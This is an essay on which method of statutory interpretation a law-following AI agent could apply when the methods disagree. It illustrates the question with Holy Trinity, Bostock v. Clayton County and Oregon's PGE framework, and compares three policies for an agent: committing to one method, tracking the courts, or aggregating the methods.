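# Which method of statutory interpretation an AI agent should apply when the methods disagree

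## Four ways to read a statute, and the choice an AI agent faces

Statutory interpretation means deciding what a statute, a law passed by a legislature, requires in a particular case. Judges do it most visibly, but so does anyone who has to obey a statute, such as a landlord, a tax preparer, or an official who issues permits. Often the meaning is clear. When it is open to argument, lawyers turn to one of several theories of how to read statutes. These theories can lead to different answers about the same words, and in many legal systems no rule settles which theory governs.

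An AI agent, a software system that carries out tasks for a user with little supervision, faces the same difficulty if its developers build it to obey the law (the idea behind "law-following AI"). A judge who is unsure can hear argument and take months to write an opinion, but the agent has to either send the payment or decline to send it.

The imaginary rule "no vehicles in the park", which law teachers have argued over since the 1950s, shows how methods of interpretation can disagree. *Statutory Interpretation* (Brannon, 2023), an overview written for the US Congress, goes through the usual examples. Nearly everyone would keep out a minivan, but it is harder to decide about an ambulance answering an emergency, or a Second World War truck that the city wants to mount on a pedestal as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle, so the words cover it. But if the city made the rule to keep the park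 safe and quiet, a truck on a pedestal does no harm to either aim.

### The four methods

Textualists hold that a statute means what its enacted words conveyed to a reasonable reader, whatever its makers hoped to achieve. Their best-known advocate was Antonin Scalia, a justice of the US Supreme Court, who made the case in a 1995 lecture, *Common-Law Courts in a Civil-Law System*. His main reason is democratic, since legislators enact words and only those words bind anybody. He compares holding people to unexpressed intentions with the emperor Nero's habit of posting edicts so high on the pillars that people could hardly read them. His practical worry is that a judge who looks for what the legislature meant, without having to tie it to what the legislature enacted, will ask what a sensible person should have meant and end up with his own opinion.

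Purposivists read a statute so as to carry out the aim it was enacted to serve. Henry Hart and Albert Sacks, who gave the theory its classic form in the mid-twentieth century, told judges to presume that legislators are reasonable people "pursuing reasonable purposes reasonably." The best reason for the view is that legislators write in general terms for situations they cannot foresee. A judge who knows what problem they were tackling can fit the words to a case they never imagined, where following the words alone may defeat the law's aim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Interpretation* explains that Hart and Sacks meant a purpose the judge attributes to an idealized legislature, which need not be one that any actual legislator had.

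Intentionalists ask what the enacting legislature intended, or would have intended had it faced the question. In 1983 Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, called this "imaginative reconstruction," in which the judge tries to think as the enacting legislators did and imagine how they would have wanted the case to come out. (He later moved to a pragmatism that gives more weight to consequences.) Intentionalism also has a democratic appeal, since the people elected those legislators and courts should carry out their decisions. Courts often use "intent" and "purpose" interchangeably, but Posner's approach differed from Hart and Sacks's. He wanted judges to respect the compromises in a bill, including where its supporters agreed to stop short of their goal.

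The standard objection to intentionalism is that a legislature has hundreds of members, many of whom never thought about the disputed point and some of whom never read the provision. Fallon (2019) reports in *The Statutory Interpretation Muddle* that textualists and purposivists now largely agree on this, and that both have responded by constructing an "objective" intention or purpose to replace the missing real one.

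Under dynamic interpretation, a statute's meaning may properly change as society and the surrounding law change, whereas most adherents of the other methods think it is fixed at enactment. Its main proponent is William Eskridge, a law professor, who defended it in an article, *Dynamic Statutory Interpretation* (1987), and in a 1994 book of the same title. In the book he argues that a statute's meaning becomes clear only through application, and that later applications arise in circumstances its drafters did not anticipate, or expose false assumptions they made. Guido Calabresi, a scholar who later became a judge, gave the related reason that repeal is hard, so people go on living under laws that no legislature would pass today. Scalia replied that unelected judges have no business deciding what laws ought to mean.

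### What interpreters look at

The methods differ mostly in which evidence counts and in what order. Ordinary meaning is how people understand a word in common speech. Judges look for it in dictionaries, books and databases of usage, but finding it still takes judgment. In *Smith v. United States* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld a longer sentence for a man who had offered an unloaded gun in exchange for cocaine, under a statute covering anyone who "uses" a firearm in a drug crime. Scalia dissented, pointing out that someone who asks whether you use a cane wants to know whether you walk with it, not whether you have an antique one hanging in the hallway. His version of textualism therefore reads words no more literally than people do in ordinary speech.

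Canons are rules of thumb for reading statutes. Some concern language, such as the rule against surplusage, under which courts should give every word and clause some effect. Others, called substantive canons, concern policy. Courts prefer a reading that avoids constitutional problems, for example, and under the rule of lenity they resolve doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. Courts generally apply substantive canons only when the text is unclear.

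Legislative history consists of the committee reports, debates and drafts a legislature produces while making a statute. Purposivists and intentionalists consult it readily, and Brannon notes that some judges trust a committee report more than a stray floor remark by a legislator who did not sponsor the bill. Textualists mostly reject it as unreliable and easy to manipulate. They are more willing to consider the sequence of amendments a legislature enacted, because those amendments are law.

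### A pastor for New York

In 1885 Congress passed the Alien Contract Labor Act, which made it unlawful to assist or encourage a foreigner's migration under a prior contract "to perform labor or service of any kind." In 1887 the Church of the Holy Trinity in New York City contracted with E. Walpole Warren, who lived in England, to become its rector. The government sued the church for the statutory fine and won in the circuit court, but a unanimous Supreme Court reversed in *Church of the Holy Trinity v. United States* (1892).

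A textualist would easily rule against the church, because a rector performs a service for his church and is paid for it. The Act's exceptions strengthen this reading. Congress exempted professional actors, artists, lecturers, singers and domestic servants. Exempting singers would have been unnecessary if the ban covered only manual labor, and ministers were not on the list. Justice David Brewer, writing for the Court, conceded nearly all of this but held that an act can fall within a statute's wording and still not be covered, because it lies outside the law's "spirit" and its makers' intention. Scalia thought that concession should have decided the case. He would let a court correct an obvious drafting error, such as "defendant" where only "plaintiff" makes sense, but he thought the legislature should fix a law that is too broad.

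A purposivist starts from the problem Congress was trying to fix. *Missing the Mark* (Blatt 2010) sets out the evidence Brewer used: the Act's title mentioned only "labor," and the committee materials dwelt on employers who shipped in cheap, unskilled workers. Hiring one clergyman adds nothing to that problem, so the church wins. But Hart and Sacks did not allow a judge to give words "a meaning they will not bear," so a careful purposivist has to argue that "labor or service of any kind" can be read to mean only manual work. The Act's title supports that reading a little, but its exceptions weaken it.

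An intentionalist reads the same committee papers to learn what Congress meant, and finds something close to a direct answer. A Senate committee noticed that a court might apply the bill to professional services, but left the wording alone because it expected courts to read the bill as covering only manual work and was anxious to pass it before the session ended. On this evidence the church wins again. Brewer also argued more broadly about what Congress could have wanted. He quoted colonial charters, state constitutions and Christopher Columbus's commission for about six pages to show that the United States "is a Christian nation," whose legislature could not have meant to punish a church for hiring a minister. Krishnakumar, in *The Hidden Legacy of Holy Trinity Church*, treats this passage as an early substantive canon, and an unusually strong one, because the Court used it to override text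 it had admitted was clear.

A dynamic interpreter asks what the Act should mean at the time of decision. According to Blatt, Eskridge defends the result by appeal to the rule of lenity, the statute's purpose and the country's long openness to the immigration of professionals. In 1891, before the Supreme Court heard the case, Congress had also added "ministers of any religious denomination" to the exceptions. Neither Brewer's opinion nor the parties' briefs mentioned the new exception, but a dynamic interpreter would have good reason to count it. This is the third method under which the church wins, though its grounds may not last. No court today would base the exemption on the nation's being Christian, so a modern defender would need another ground, such as a reading that avoids conflict with the constitutional protection of religion.

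So three methods favor the church and one goes against it. The count means less than it seems to, because the three share much of their evidence and a small change in the facts would split them. Suppose the church had hired an English accountant. Under Brewer's account of congressional intent, he would be admitted, since everyone who does intellectual work is exempt. Blatt thinks Congress probably meant to spare ministers and had no general exemption for intellectual work in mind, so under his account of the same intent the accountant would be barred.

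### Doubts that research can settle, and one that it may not

An agent asked to arrange Warren's passage could be unsure about several different things. It might not know the facts. The Act covered only contracts made before the migrant came, so the agent would need to know the date on the contract and whether the church was paying him. It could find out by reading the papers.

An agent might know the facts and its method and still be unsure what the method implies. This happens repeatedly in the debate over *Holy Trinity*. Adrian Vermeule, a legal scholar, argues that the Court misread the legislative history. The bill did not pass in the session when the Senate committee was in a hurry, and it came back in the next session with several amendments, none of which exempted intellectual work. Chomsky (2000), in *Unlocking the Mysteries of Holy Trinity*, argues that the complete history shows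 the Court was right. Both are answering the intentionalist's question of what Congress meant. The 1891 exception is also ambiguous. Blatt takes it as evidence of what Congress had meant all along, but a court remarked in 1903 that the additions might suggest the original ban was broad. Textualists also disagree with each other, as they did in *Bostock v. Clayton County*. More reading and better argument reduce this kind of doubt, though they may not remove it.

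Method uncertainty is doubt about which method is right, and it can remain even when the facts, the text and every method's answer are known. *Arlington Central School District v. Murphy* (2006) is a nearly pure example. The parents of a child with a disability had won a suit against a school district under a statute that let courts award "reasonable attorneys' fees as part of the costs." They also wanted back what they had paid an expert. Justice Samuel Alito, for the majority, found nothing in the words that even hinted at expert fees. Justice Stephen Breyer, in dissent, relied on the legislative history and on the statute's aim of securing a good education for such children. He granted that his reading was "linguistically the less natural" but thought it "legislatively the more likely." He and the majority had the same record but disagreed about what should count.

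Fallon argues that more information does not end such disputes because, in a seriously disputed case, there is no linguistic fact to find. A legislature is not a speaker with one intention. The parties are really arguing about which way of assigning a meaning would make the exercise of judicial and governmental power most legitimate. That is a question of political morality, and consulting dictionaries or archives does not settle it. Many textualists would reject this description because they hold that the text simply is the law, which is the claim their opponents deny. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the deadlock further back, to disagreement about whether legal interpretation aims to find the linguistic meaning of a text, find its contribution to the law, or resolve disputes well. It also warns against confusing uncertainty with indeterminacy, since there may be a right answer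 about method even though nobody has been able to establish it to everyone else's satisfaction.

Lawyers who mix the methods, as most probably do, still have to decide which consideration wins when two conflict. A survey of forty-two federal appeals judges by Abbe Gluck and Posner found that the prevailing approach was "intentional eclecticism." Pluralist theorists have mostly not tried to give a rigorous account of how to resolve such conflicts. The only information that would help is a binding rule of method, which an agent can look up like any other law where a legislature or high court has set one.

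The methods give the same answer to most legal questions. All of them keep the minivan out of the park. Textualists and purposivists use many of the same tools, and modern purposivists generally treat the text as the starting point and as a limit. Lawrence Solan, a scholar of law and language whom Brannon cites, wrote in 2005 that the two camps "agree upon almost everything." The best-known cases make disagreement look more common than it is, because the US Supreme Court hears about one petition in a hundred and usually picks questions that have already divided the lower courts. An agent that books travel and files forms will mostly deal with questions that no one would think of litigating. But it will handle many thousands of tasks, and some of them will resemble Warren's contract.

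### Three policies for an agent

An agent needs some way of acting when the methods part, and three candidates cover most of the possibilities.

Committing means applying one method to every statute, even when the result looks odd. The developers choose the method in advance. An agent committed to textualism would have refused to arrange Warren's passage, while one committed to intentionalism and persuaded by the Senate report would have arranged it.

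Court-tracking means reading a statute as the court with authority over it would. The agent predicts that court's reading and sets aside its own assessment of the methods, so its way of reading changes from one jurisdiction to the next. In Warren's case, the agent would also have had to decide which court to predict, since the circuit court ruled against the church and the Supreme Court ruled for it.

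Aggregating means giving each method a weight and acting on the combined verdict. The weights are credences, degrees of belief between 0 and 1 that a method is the right one. An agent with a credence of 0.4 in textualism and 0.6 spread over the other three methods would consider how seriously wrong each option is according to each method, rather than siding with the church just because 0.6 is more than 0.4. Philosophers have developed theories of this kind for people torn between rival ethical views.

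The choice is pressing because an agent can't wait for a court to rule. In 1887 the Supreme Court's decision was five years away. An agent working for the church could book the pastor's passage, which treats the contract as lawful and goes against textualism, or decline to book it, which goes against the other three methods. If the agent asks the church what to do, it leaves the decision to the party that wants its pastor, and it still needs a rule for when to ask and whether to accept the answer. If it refuses whenever any method forbids the act, the strictest method always wins. If the developers don't specify a method, the agent's training and whatever it happens to look up will determine which reading it acts on.

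A court must decide a case within its jurisdiction even when the statute is hard, as Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in 1821. But the court hears both sides first, and its ruling also settles the question for the next church. The agent's reading doesn't settle the question, and the church pays the fine if a court later disagrees with that reading.

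## Bostock v. Clayton County: three textualist opinions, two answers

In *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), three U.S. Supreme Court justices wrote opinions about the same sentence of Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. All three claimed to apply the ordinary public meaning the sentence had when Congress enacted it, but they disagreed about whether it protects gay and transgender workers. This disagreement matters to developers who want an agent to read statutes predictably, because they may be drawn to textualism by its defenders' claim that it leaves the reader little discretion.

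### Three dismissals and one sentence

Gerald Bostock was a child welfare advocate in Clayton County, Georgia, and the county won national awards under his leadership. Not long after he joined a gay softball league, the county fired him for conduct "unbecoming" an employee. Donald Zarda taught skydiving in New York, and his company fired him days after he mentioned that he was gay. Aimee Stephens presented as a man when a Michigan funeral home hired her. In her sixth year there, she wrote to her employer that she planned to live and work as a woman after her vacation, and the funeral home fired her before she left.

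All three sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which makes it unlawful for an employer to refuse to hire, discharge or otherwise discriminate against any individual "because of such individual's race, color, religion, sex, or national origin." One federal appeals court ruled against Bostock, while two others let the Zarda and Stephens claims proceed. For purposes of the Supreme Court case, the employers did not dispute that they had fired the three for being gay or transgender. The only question was whether that amounts to firing someone because of sex.

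On June 15, 2020, the Court ruled 6–3 for the employees. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote the majority opinion, which Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Ginsburg, Breyer, Sotomayor and Kagan joined. Justice Samuel Alito wrote a dissent, which Justice Clarence Thomas joined, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh dissented separately.

### Gorsuch: change the sex and see what happens

Gorsuch interpreted the sentence term by term. He accepted, for the sake of argument, the employers' position that "sex" in 1964 meant the biological difference between male and female. He then took "because of" to mean "by reason of," which in legal usage refers to but-for causation. A factor is a but-for cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it, and one outcome can have several such causes. If a collision happens both because one driver ran a red light and because the other turned without signaling,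 each lapse is a but-for cause. Congress has written "solely" or "primarily because of" into other statutes, but not into this provision.

A dictionary of the period defined "discriminate against" as treating a person worse than others. Earlier decisions added that the worse treatment must be intentional. Gorsuch relied most on the word "individual," which Congress used three times in the sentence. He inferred that an employer cannot defend itself by showing that it treats men and women equally as groups. On his reading, an employer that fires Hannah for being insufficiently feminine and Bob for being insufficiently masculine has broken the law twice.

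Together, these readings mean that an employer violates Title VII if it would have decided differently had the employee's sex been different. Gorsuch applied this test to an employer with two workers who are both attracted to men and who, in the employer's eyes, differ only in that one is a man and the other a woman. If the employer fires the man for being attracted to men and keeps the woman, it punishes him for something it accepts in her. He would have kept his job had he been a woman, so his sex is a but-for cause of the dismissal. An employer who fires a transgender woman, but would keep an otherwise identical colleague whose sex at birth was female, violates Title VII for the same reason.

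Gorsuch cited three earlier decisions as support. In 1971 the Court ruled against a company that refused to hire mothers of young children but hired fathers, even though the company favored women overall. In 1978 it ruled against an employer that charged women more for their pensions because women tend to live longer. In 1998 it let a man sue over sexual harassment by male co-workers. The employers could all have blamed some factor other than sex, such as motherhood or life expectancy, but that did not defeat the claims.

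### Which trait to hold constant

Alito thought Gorsuch's pair of workers "loads the dice," and he added two more people. An employer who refuses to employ gay people would treat the four as follows.

| Worker | Attracted to | Attracted to own sex? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | Men | Yes | Fired |
| Woman | Men | No | Kept |
| Woman | Women | Yes | Fired |
| Man | Women | No | Kept |

Gorsuch compared a man and a woman who are both attracted to men, and found that only their sex differs. Alito compared a man and a woman who are each attracted to their own sex. The employer fires both, so he concluded that it acted on sexual orientation and that sex played no part. Both comparisons are accurate, and nobody can tell from the words "because of" alone which one to make.

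Gorsuch defended his choice of comparison with the example of an employer who hires only men as mechanics and only women as secretaries. The employers in the case would hold constant the trait of defying traditional roles, and so compare a woman who applies to be a mechanic with a man who applies to be a secretary. The employer in the example rejects both, so sex would no longer explain the rejections, a result no one accepts. Alito, discussing sex stereotypes, answered that the requirement to be attracted to the opposite sex applies equally to men and women. But so does the requirement to keep to the jobs of one's own sex, so his answer does not distinguish the mechanic example.

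Alito had a similar difficulty with interracial marriage. Lower courts have held that firing people for marrying someone of another race is race discrimination, even though the employer applies the rule to every race. Alito justified those rulings by arguing that hostility to such marriages was part of a system for holding Black people down, whereas he saw no comparable project to subjugate men or women behind discrimination against gay people. He conceded that, without this history, the rulings are not easy to fit to the terms of Title VII. Gorsuch has the stronger argument here because he can apply one comparison throughout, but he also needed precedent to show that it was the right one.

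### The reader of 1964

Alito objected more broadly that legislators communicate with a particular community at a particular time, and he warned textualists against reading their words like a message that a radio telescope has picked up from an unknown civilization. He imagined a group of average Americans reading the bill in 1964 so they could write to their representatives about it. They would have recognized the language from earlier laws. California's 1879 constitution forbade disqualifying people from a trade "on account of sex," and the Nineteenth Amendment used the same words in 1920 to secure women's right to vote. In both, the phrase meant equal treatment for men and women.

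Those Americans also lived in a country where psychiatrists classified homosexuality as a mental disorder, every state but Illinois made sodomy a crime, and federal agencies could refuse to employ gay people. Alito concluded that it would not have occurred to them that the bill protected gay workers.

Gorsuch agreed that the statute's words carry their 1964 meaning but denied that this excludes gay and transgender employees, because readers can understand a rule without foreseeing everything it covers. He also agreed that history can show that a word's usage has changed. In 1931 the Court refused to apply a 1919 law on stolen vehicles to an airplane, because in everyday speech in 1919 "vehicle" meant something that moved on land. But the employers in *Bostock* had accepted his account of each term, so in his view their only remaining objection was that the result was surprising.

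Alito's examples of "on account of sex" deserve more weight than his evidence about attitudes because they bear directly on what the phrase conveyed. The evidence about attitudes mainly shows that few people in 1964 would have wanted the law to protect gay workers.

### Kavanaugh: literal and ordinary meaning

Kavanaugh assumed for the sake of argument that firing a man for being gay literally involves a distinction based on sex, but he disagreed with Gorsuch about the next step. He argued that courts should follow ordinary meaning where it differs from literal meaning, and should look for the ordinary meaning of a phrase as a whole. A baby stroller is literally a vehicle, but no good judge would apply a ban on vehicles in the park to one. The phrase "cold war" does not mean any war fought in winter. Scalia's example of the cane in the hallway, from his *Smith* dissent, rested on the same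 idea.

Kavanaugh then cited evidence that people treat sex discrimination and sexual orientation discrimination as different things. Bostock and Zarda would have told their friends that they were fired for being gay. When Congress wants to forbid discrimination by sexual orientation, it lists sexual orientation alongside sex, and most states that forbid it do the same. President Nixon banned sex discrimination in federal employment in 1969, but sexual orientation wasn't covered until President Clinton issued a separate order in 1998. In the first ten federal appeals courts to consider whether Title VII covers sexual orientation discrimination, all thirty judges said it does not.

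Gorsuch agreed that a phrase can mean something narrower than its parts, but he found no evidence that this one did. When people are asked why something happened, they name the cause most useful to the listener. The mother in the 1971 case would probably have told her friends that the company turned her away because she had small children, and she still won. Gorsuch answered the point about the thirty judges by noting that federal judges had also long accepted readings of Title VII that left out mothers and victims of sexual harassment.

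Kavanaugh's evidence shows that people use separate labels for sex discrimination and sexual orientation discrimination, but the two categories can still overlap. He accepted that sexual harassment can be sex discrimination, though the terms are not synonyms. But Gorsuch was too quick to write that the dissenters offered no alternative account of the language. Kavanaugh offered one, though he supported it mostly by showing what the statutory phrase leaves out.

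### The choices a textualist still has to make

A reader who has adopted textualism, and even ordinary public meaning at enactment, must still decide, among other things, whether to build up a phrase's meaning from its words or take the phrase as a unit. Gorsuch and Kavanaugh split over this again a year later in *Niz-Chavez v. Garland* (2021). The statute required the government to serve "a notice to appear" on an immigrant it wanted to remove. Gorsuch read "a" to require one document containing all the necessary information. Kavanaugh thought this too literal and would have let the government send the information in stages. Thomas, who had opposed Gorsuch in *Bostock*, sided with him this time.

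The reader must also choose between ordinary and legal usage. Gorsuch's dictionary sense of "because of" is everyday English, but the but-for test he derived from it comes, in his words, from "the language of law." Kavanaugh relied on common parlance. McGinnis and Rappaport (2024), in *What Is Original Public Meaning?*, ask whether public meaning is the meaning ordinary people would find in a text or the one people who know more about the law would find. They think many commentators choose the lay meaning by mistake, and that the choice between the two meanings can change the outcome of important cases.

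A textualist must also choose the date of the reading and whose reading counts. All three justices chose 1964, though Kavanaugh said the date hardly mattered because the phrase means the same today. *Unoriginal Textualism* (2022) notes that lawyers long derived the Constitution's fixed meaning from the intentions of the people who wrote or adopted it, and moved to its public meaning at the time only in recent decades. A textualist who sets intentions aside needs a separate reason to choose the date of enactment. Gorsuch's reason was that people rely on the original meaning to settle their rights.

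Alito also imagined the statute's reader differently, as an average citizen of 1964 with that citizen's assumptions, while Gorsuch's reader was closer to a lawyer who takes a clause apart and accepts whatever logically follows.

The level of generality affects two choices. The first is whether to describe the second trait in the table as attraction to men or as attraction to one's own sex. The second is whether to state the rule as "treat men and women equally" or "never let an individual's sex affect a decision". Those two rules give the same result for most employers but different results for this one.

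The last of these choices is how much weight to give the applications people expected a statute to have. Gorsuch gave them none once the text was plain, and he doubted that anyone could measure them, since it is unclear how many people must foresee an application or how soon after enactment. In 1965 the agency that enforces Title VII thought separate job listings for men and women were simply helpful, so a court that enforced only expected applications would have to undo much of the law. Kavanaugh also disclaimed reliance on what legislators had in mind. He distinguished a new meaning, which judges may not supply, from a new application of an old meaning, as when Title VII reaches a social media company that no one could have imagined in 1964. The distinction is sound, but the justices disagreed about whether *Bostock* involved a new meaning or a new application.

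Judges face the same choices in cases unrelated to sex discrimination. In *Bittner v. United States* (2023), a statute set a penalty of up to $10,000 for violating the duty to report foreign bank accounts. Gorsuch counted one violation for each defective report. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, another textualist, relied on other textual canons in her dissent and counted one for each account. The Court's textualists have also split over the major questions doctrine, which concerns how clearly Congress must speak before an agency may adopt a far-reaching policy.

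### One textualism or several

Grove (2020) gives the best-known description of the split in *Bostock* in *Which Textualism?*. She calls Gorsuch's approach "formalistic textualism," in which interpreters parse the text closely, attend to its semantic context and play down other concerns. She calls the dissenters' approach "flexible textualism" because it lets interpreters use social context and practical consequences to make sense of a text. She prefers formalistic textualism on grounds of judicial legitimacy, but adds that even readers who disagree should recognize that judges apply more than one kind of textualism.

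Other scholars have mostly accepted the description. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, called it "long overdue." According to *Progressive Textualism*, a majority of law professors now say they accept or lean toward textualism in reading statutes, so the pressing question is now which kind. *Faces of Formalism* describes formalists, a wider group that includes textualists, as sharing the core principle that interpretation should direct decisions and restrain judges' views about what the law ought to be. They disagree beyond that, and some formalists, as well as their critics, have remarked that textualism can look as open-ended as the methods it was supposed to replace.

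The opinions do not all fit neatly into Grove's two categories. Alito's account of attitudes in 1964 is plainly about social context. But Kavanaugh's argument that a phrase can mean less than its individual words suggest is about semantics, and a formalistic textualist could make it too.

### Asking ordinary readers

Alito made the dispute sound like one a survey could settle. If every living American had been surveyed in 1964, he wrote, it would have been hard to find any who shared the majority's reading. Around the time of *Bostock*, scholars began running similar surveys, though of people living now. *Testing Textualism's "Ordinary Meaning"* (2022) describes new research comparing ordinary people's answers to statutory questions with what textualist judges said the words meant.

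*Finding Original Public Meaning* (Macleod 2021) is the work closest to *Bostock*. Textualists say that original public meaning is an empirical question, and James Macleod, a law professor, tested it with survey experiments on nationally representative samples. Participants applied Title VII's causal language to cases in context rather than explaining its meaning in the abstract. Macleod reports that the results "strongly favor" the employees' claim that the original public meaning prohibits workplace discrimination against gay and transgender people.

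Alito cited a different kind of evidence for the opposite reading. A scholar named Phillips had searched a large database of documents from the period for the pattern "discriminate against" someone "because of" a trait. Phillips found that writers of the time used it for treatment motivated by prejudice against people with that particular trait. On that usage, an employer who fires both gay men and lesbians, and has nothing against men or women as such, does not discriminate because of sex.

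The two empirical methods disagree, and an earlier study gives reason for caution about both. In *Testing Ordinary Meaning* (2020), Kevin Tobia used surveys to test dictionaries and corpus linguistics (the study of usage in large collections of text), which judges rely on to find ordinary meaning. He found that people's understanding of terms can differ from what these tools suggest.

Macleod's result is evidence against the claim that no ordinary speaker could hold the employees' reading. It is a particular problem for Kavanaugh, who said that the phrase means today what it meant in 1964 and so cannot easily object that the survey respondents are present-day readers. Alito can make that objection, because on his view the social setting of 1964 helped give the words their meaning, and no survey can now reach readers in that setting.

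A survey also can't show which question to ask. If asked why Bostock lost his job, a person will probably say it was because he is gay. If asked whether the county would have fired a woman for dating men, the same person will probably say no. Kavanaugh's theory calls for the first question and Gorsuch's for the second. And if McGinnis and Rappaport are right that the relevant reader may know some law, a survey of the general public samples the wrong people.

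### "Be a textualist" as an instruction

Suppose that in 2018 a company told an AI agent to prepare a worker's dismissal and said the reason was that he was gay. The state had no law of its own on the subject, and the agent's developers had committed it to textualism. The agent should have refused if it followed Gorsuch's opinion, but under either dissent Title VII would not have barred the dismissal.

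More detailed instructions would have helped the agent less than one might expect. Telling it to apply ordinary public meaning as of 1964 or to follow *Reading Law*, the treatise Scalia wrote with Bryan Garner, would not have decided the case, because all three justices applied that meaning and cited that treatise. An instruction to ignore legislative history would not have ruled out Kavanaugh's argument, which rests on usage. An instruction to read phrases as wholes would not have settled the case for Kavanaugh, because Gorsuch accepted that principle and thought it made no difference here. Asking for Grove's formalistic textualism would probably have led the agent to refuse. To be certain of the answer, the developers would have had to specify which trait to hold constant, which would have meant deciding the case themselves.

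An agent interpreting the statute in Bostock might not have noticed any ambiguity. Gorsuch found none, Alito wrote that the answer "could not be clearer," and Kavanaugh wrote that it was "plainly no." A developer could sensibly let an agent act alone where the text is plain and require it to consult a person where the text is ambiguous, but an agent that reasoned like any of these justices would have seen no need to consult anyone.

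Since June 2020, an agent given the same request has been able to look up the Court's holding on whether the dismissal was lawful. The holding doesn't settle other questions about the same words. Gorsuch left bathrooms, locker rooms and dress codes for later cases, and courts have since had to interpret the word "sex" in other laws.

### The textualist reply

Textualists can grant most of this and still defend their method, because people who apply a sound method can reach different answers when one of them makes a mistake. Alito, who compared the majority opinion to a pirate ship sailing under a textualist flag, thought textualism had an answer in *Bostock* and the Court got it wrong. Gorsuch could likewise argue that the dissents misapplied the method.

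Textualism also kept some arguments out. When a federal appeals court reached the same result in 2017, Posner agreed with it but wanted the judges to admit that they were giving the 1964 statute a meaning its Congress would not have accepted. No justice defended this approach, known as dynamic interpretation, in *Bostock*, and Gorsuch refused to weigh the policy consequences the employers warned about. This left the justices with a narrower dispute about what one sentence conveyed, rather than whether the law ought to protect gay workers.

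Most cases are not like *Bostock*, and a method that gives its users the same answer in nearly all the others is still useful. But where every method agrees, purposivism works equally well, so those cases give no reason to commit an agent to textualism in particular. This defense of textualism depends on cases where textualists agree with one another and other interpreters disagree with them. Warren's contract is such a case, since textualists of either kind would rule against the church.

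Interpreters can also stop agreeing about a statute whose words have not changed. Until 2017, every federal appeals court that had considered the question read Title VII to exclude sexual orientation. An agent built in 2015 could have taken that unanimity as proof that the text was plain and confidently prepared firings like Bostock's, which the Supreme Court held unlawful in 2020.

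## Oregon from PGE to Gaines: a court that bound itself to a method

The justices in *Bostock* shared a theory of reading but had no agreed list of steps, so each could weigh the evidence differently. The Oregon Supreme Court had set out such a list in 1993, with three steps for reading any statute, in *Portland General Electric Co. v. Bureau of Labor and Industries*, which Oregon lawyers call *PGE*. For sixteen years the court treated those steps as binding precedent, a practice known as methodological stare decisis.

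A power company employee wanted to use his saved paid sick leave during his parental leave. The company refused, and the state labor bureau ruled the refusal unlawful. The court of appeals upheld the bureau's ruling in *Portland General Electric Co. v. Bureau of Labor & Industries*, though Chief Judge Joseph dissented and accused the majority of making policy. The Supreme Court also sided with the bureau in *PGE v. Bureau of Labor and Industries* (1993), in a unanimous opinion by Justice Van Hoomissen.

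### Three steps in a fixed order

At the first step, a court reads the text together with its context, meaning the rest of the statute and related statutes. It may use canons about language, such as the rule that judges should not insert what the legislature left out. The court goes on to the legislative history "if, but only if," the legislature's intent is unclear after the first step. If the intent is still unclear, the court may turn to "general maxims of statutory construction," which include most of the substantive canons.

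The order draws on more than one of the four methods. Its stated goal is legislative intent, but its first step would suit a textualist. Gluck (2010), in *The States as Laboratories of Statutory Interpretation*, calls the approach "modified textualism." A textualist like Scalia would never open the legislative history, and would use the rule of lenity or the preference for constitutional readings much sooner. The Oregon court moved the rule against absurd results to the last step, reasoning that judges who rewrote a clear statute to avoid an odd result would be guessing at what the legislature wanted. Judge Haselton of the state court of appeals still applied *PGE*, though he complained in 1999 that fidelity to it had "driven our court to patently silly results."

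A later criminal case shows how the first step works. In 2004 a sergeant at a county jail noticed that the file of an inmate, Artissa Gaines, had no frontal photograph. He told her three times to go to the booking area to have one taken. She refused each time but did not physically resist. The state charged her under a statute that forbids obstructing government administration "by means of intimidation, force, physical or economic interference or obstacle."

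In *State v. Gaines* (2007), three judges of the Oregon Court of Appeals looked up "interference" and "obstacle" in Webster's dictionary. Interference includes hampering an activity, and an obstacle is something that stands in the way. Gaines argued that "physical" means relating to the body and that her refusal was only verbal. The judges answered that failing to move one's body also relates to the body. They compared her with a man who had refused to remove a crutch that was keeping deputies out of a house. They upheld the conviction without going past the first step.

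### How often the court went past the text

To test the common academic view that judges cannot agree on a method, Gluck combined two earlier counts of Oregon Supreme Court decisions with one of her own. The earlier counts came from Steven Johansen and from Wilsey (2008), whose *Paltry, General & Eclectic* urged the court to scrap *PGE*.

| Period | Cases applying *PGE* | Reached legislative history | Reached general maxims |
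|---|---|---|---|
| 1993–1998 | 137 | 33 | 11 |
| 1999–2006 | 150 | 9 | 0 |
| 2006–May 2009 | 35 | 6 | 1 |

For comparison, Gluck and a student read the court's decisions from 1988 to 1992. In 71 of the 105 relevant cases, the court turned to legislative history or substantive canons at the outset, even where it declared the text clear. Gluck found twenty dissents from after 1993 that discussed the *PGE* method, and in every one the dissenter accepted that it applied. Lawyers organized their briefs around the three steps. The federal appeals court that covers Oregon used the steps to read Oregon statutes, and they were still in use after all but one of the justices who had adopted them had left the Oregon court.

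The figures show that the court committed itself to an order of interpretive steps, but they are weaker evidence that it applied those steps the same way throughout. The court went on to legislative history in about 24% of cases in the first period and 6% in the second, though the written test had not changed. Oregon's statutes are unlikely to have become so much clearer. Differences in the mix of cases and in who counted them may explain some of the drop, but the justices had probably also become quicker to call a text clear.

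The court also followed its method less strictly than its reputation suggests. When it revisited *PGE* in 2009, it admitted that it had sometimes read the legislative history without first finding the statute ambiguous, usually to confirm what it already thought. Five of the decisions it listed date from 2004 to 2006, within the period for which Wilsey counted only nine uses of legislative history. His total includes those five only if he counted reading the history for confirmation as reaching the second step.

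Jack Landau, who sat on the court of appeals before joining the Supreme Court, had what he called a "love-hate attitude" to *PGE*. In *Oregon as a Laboratory of Statutory Interpretation* (2011), he recalls that before 1993 lawyers cited everything they could find, hoping something would persuade the court. He credits *PGE* with ending this and with making judges take the text seriously. But he thought the order it brought was "largely superficial," because the court had sorted the existing rules into three groups without asking whether they were any good. The rule against surplusage, for example, assumes that legislators never repeat themselves, but lawyers have deliberately repeated themselves since at least the fourteenth century.

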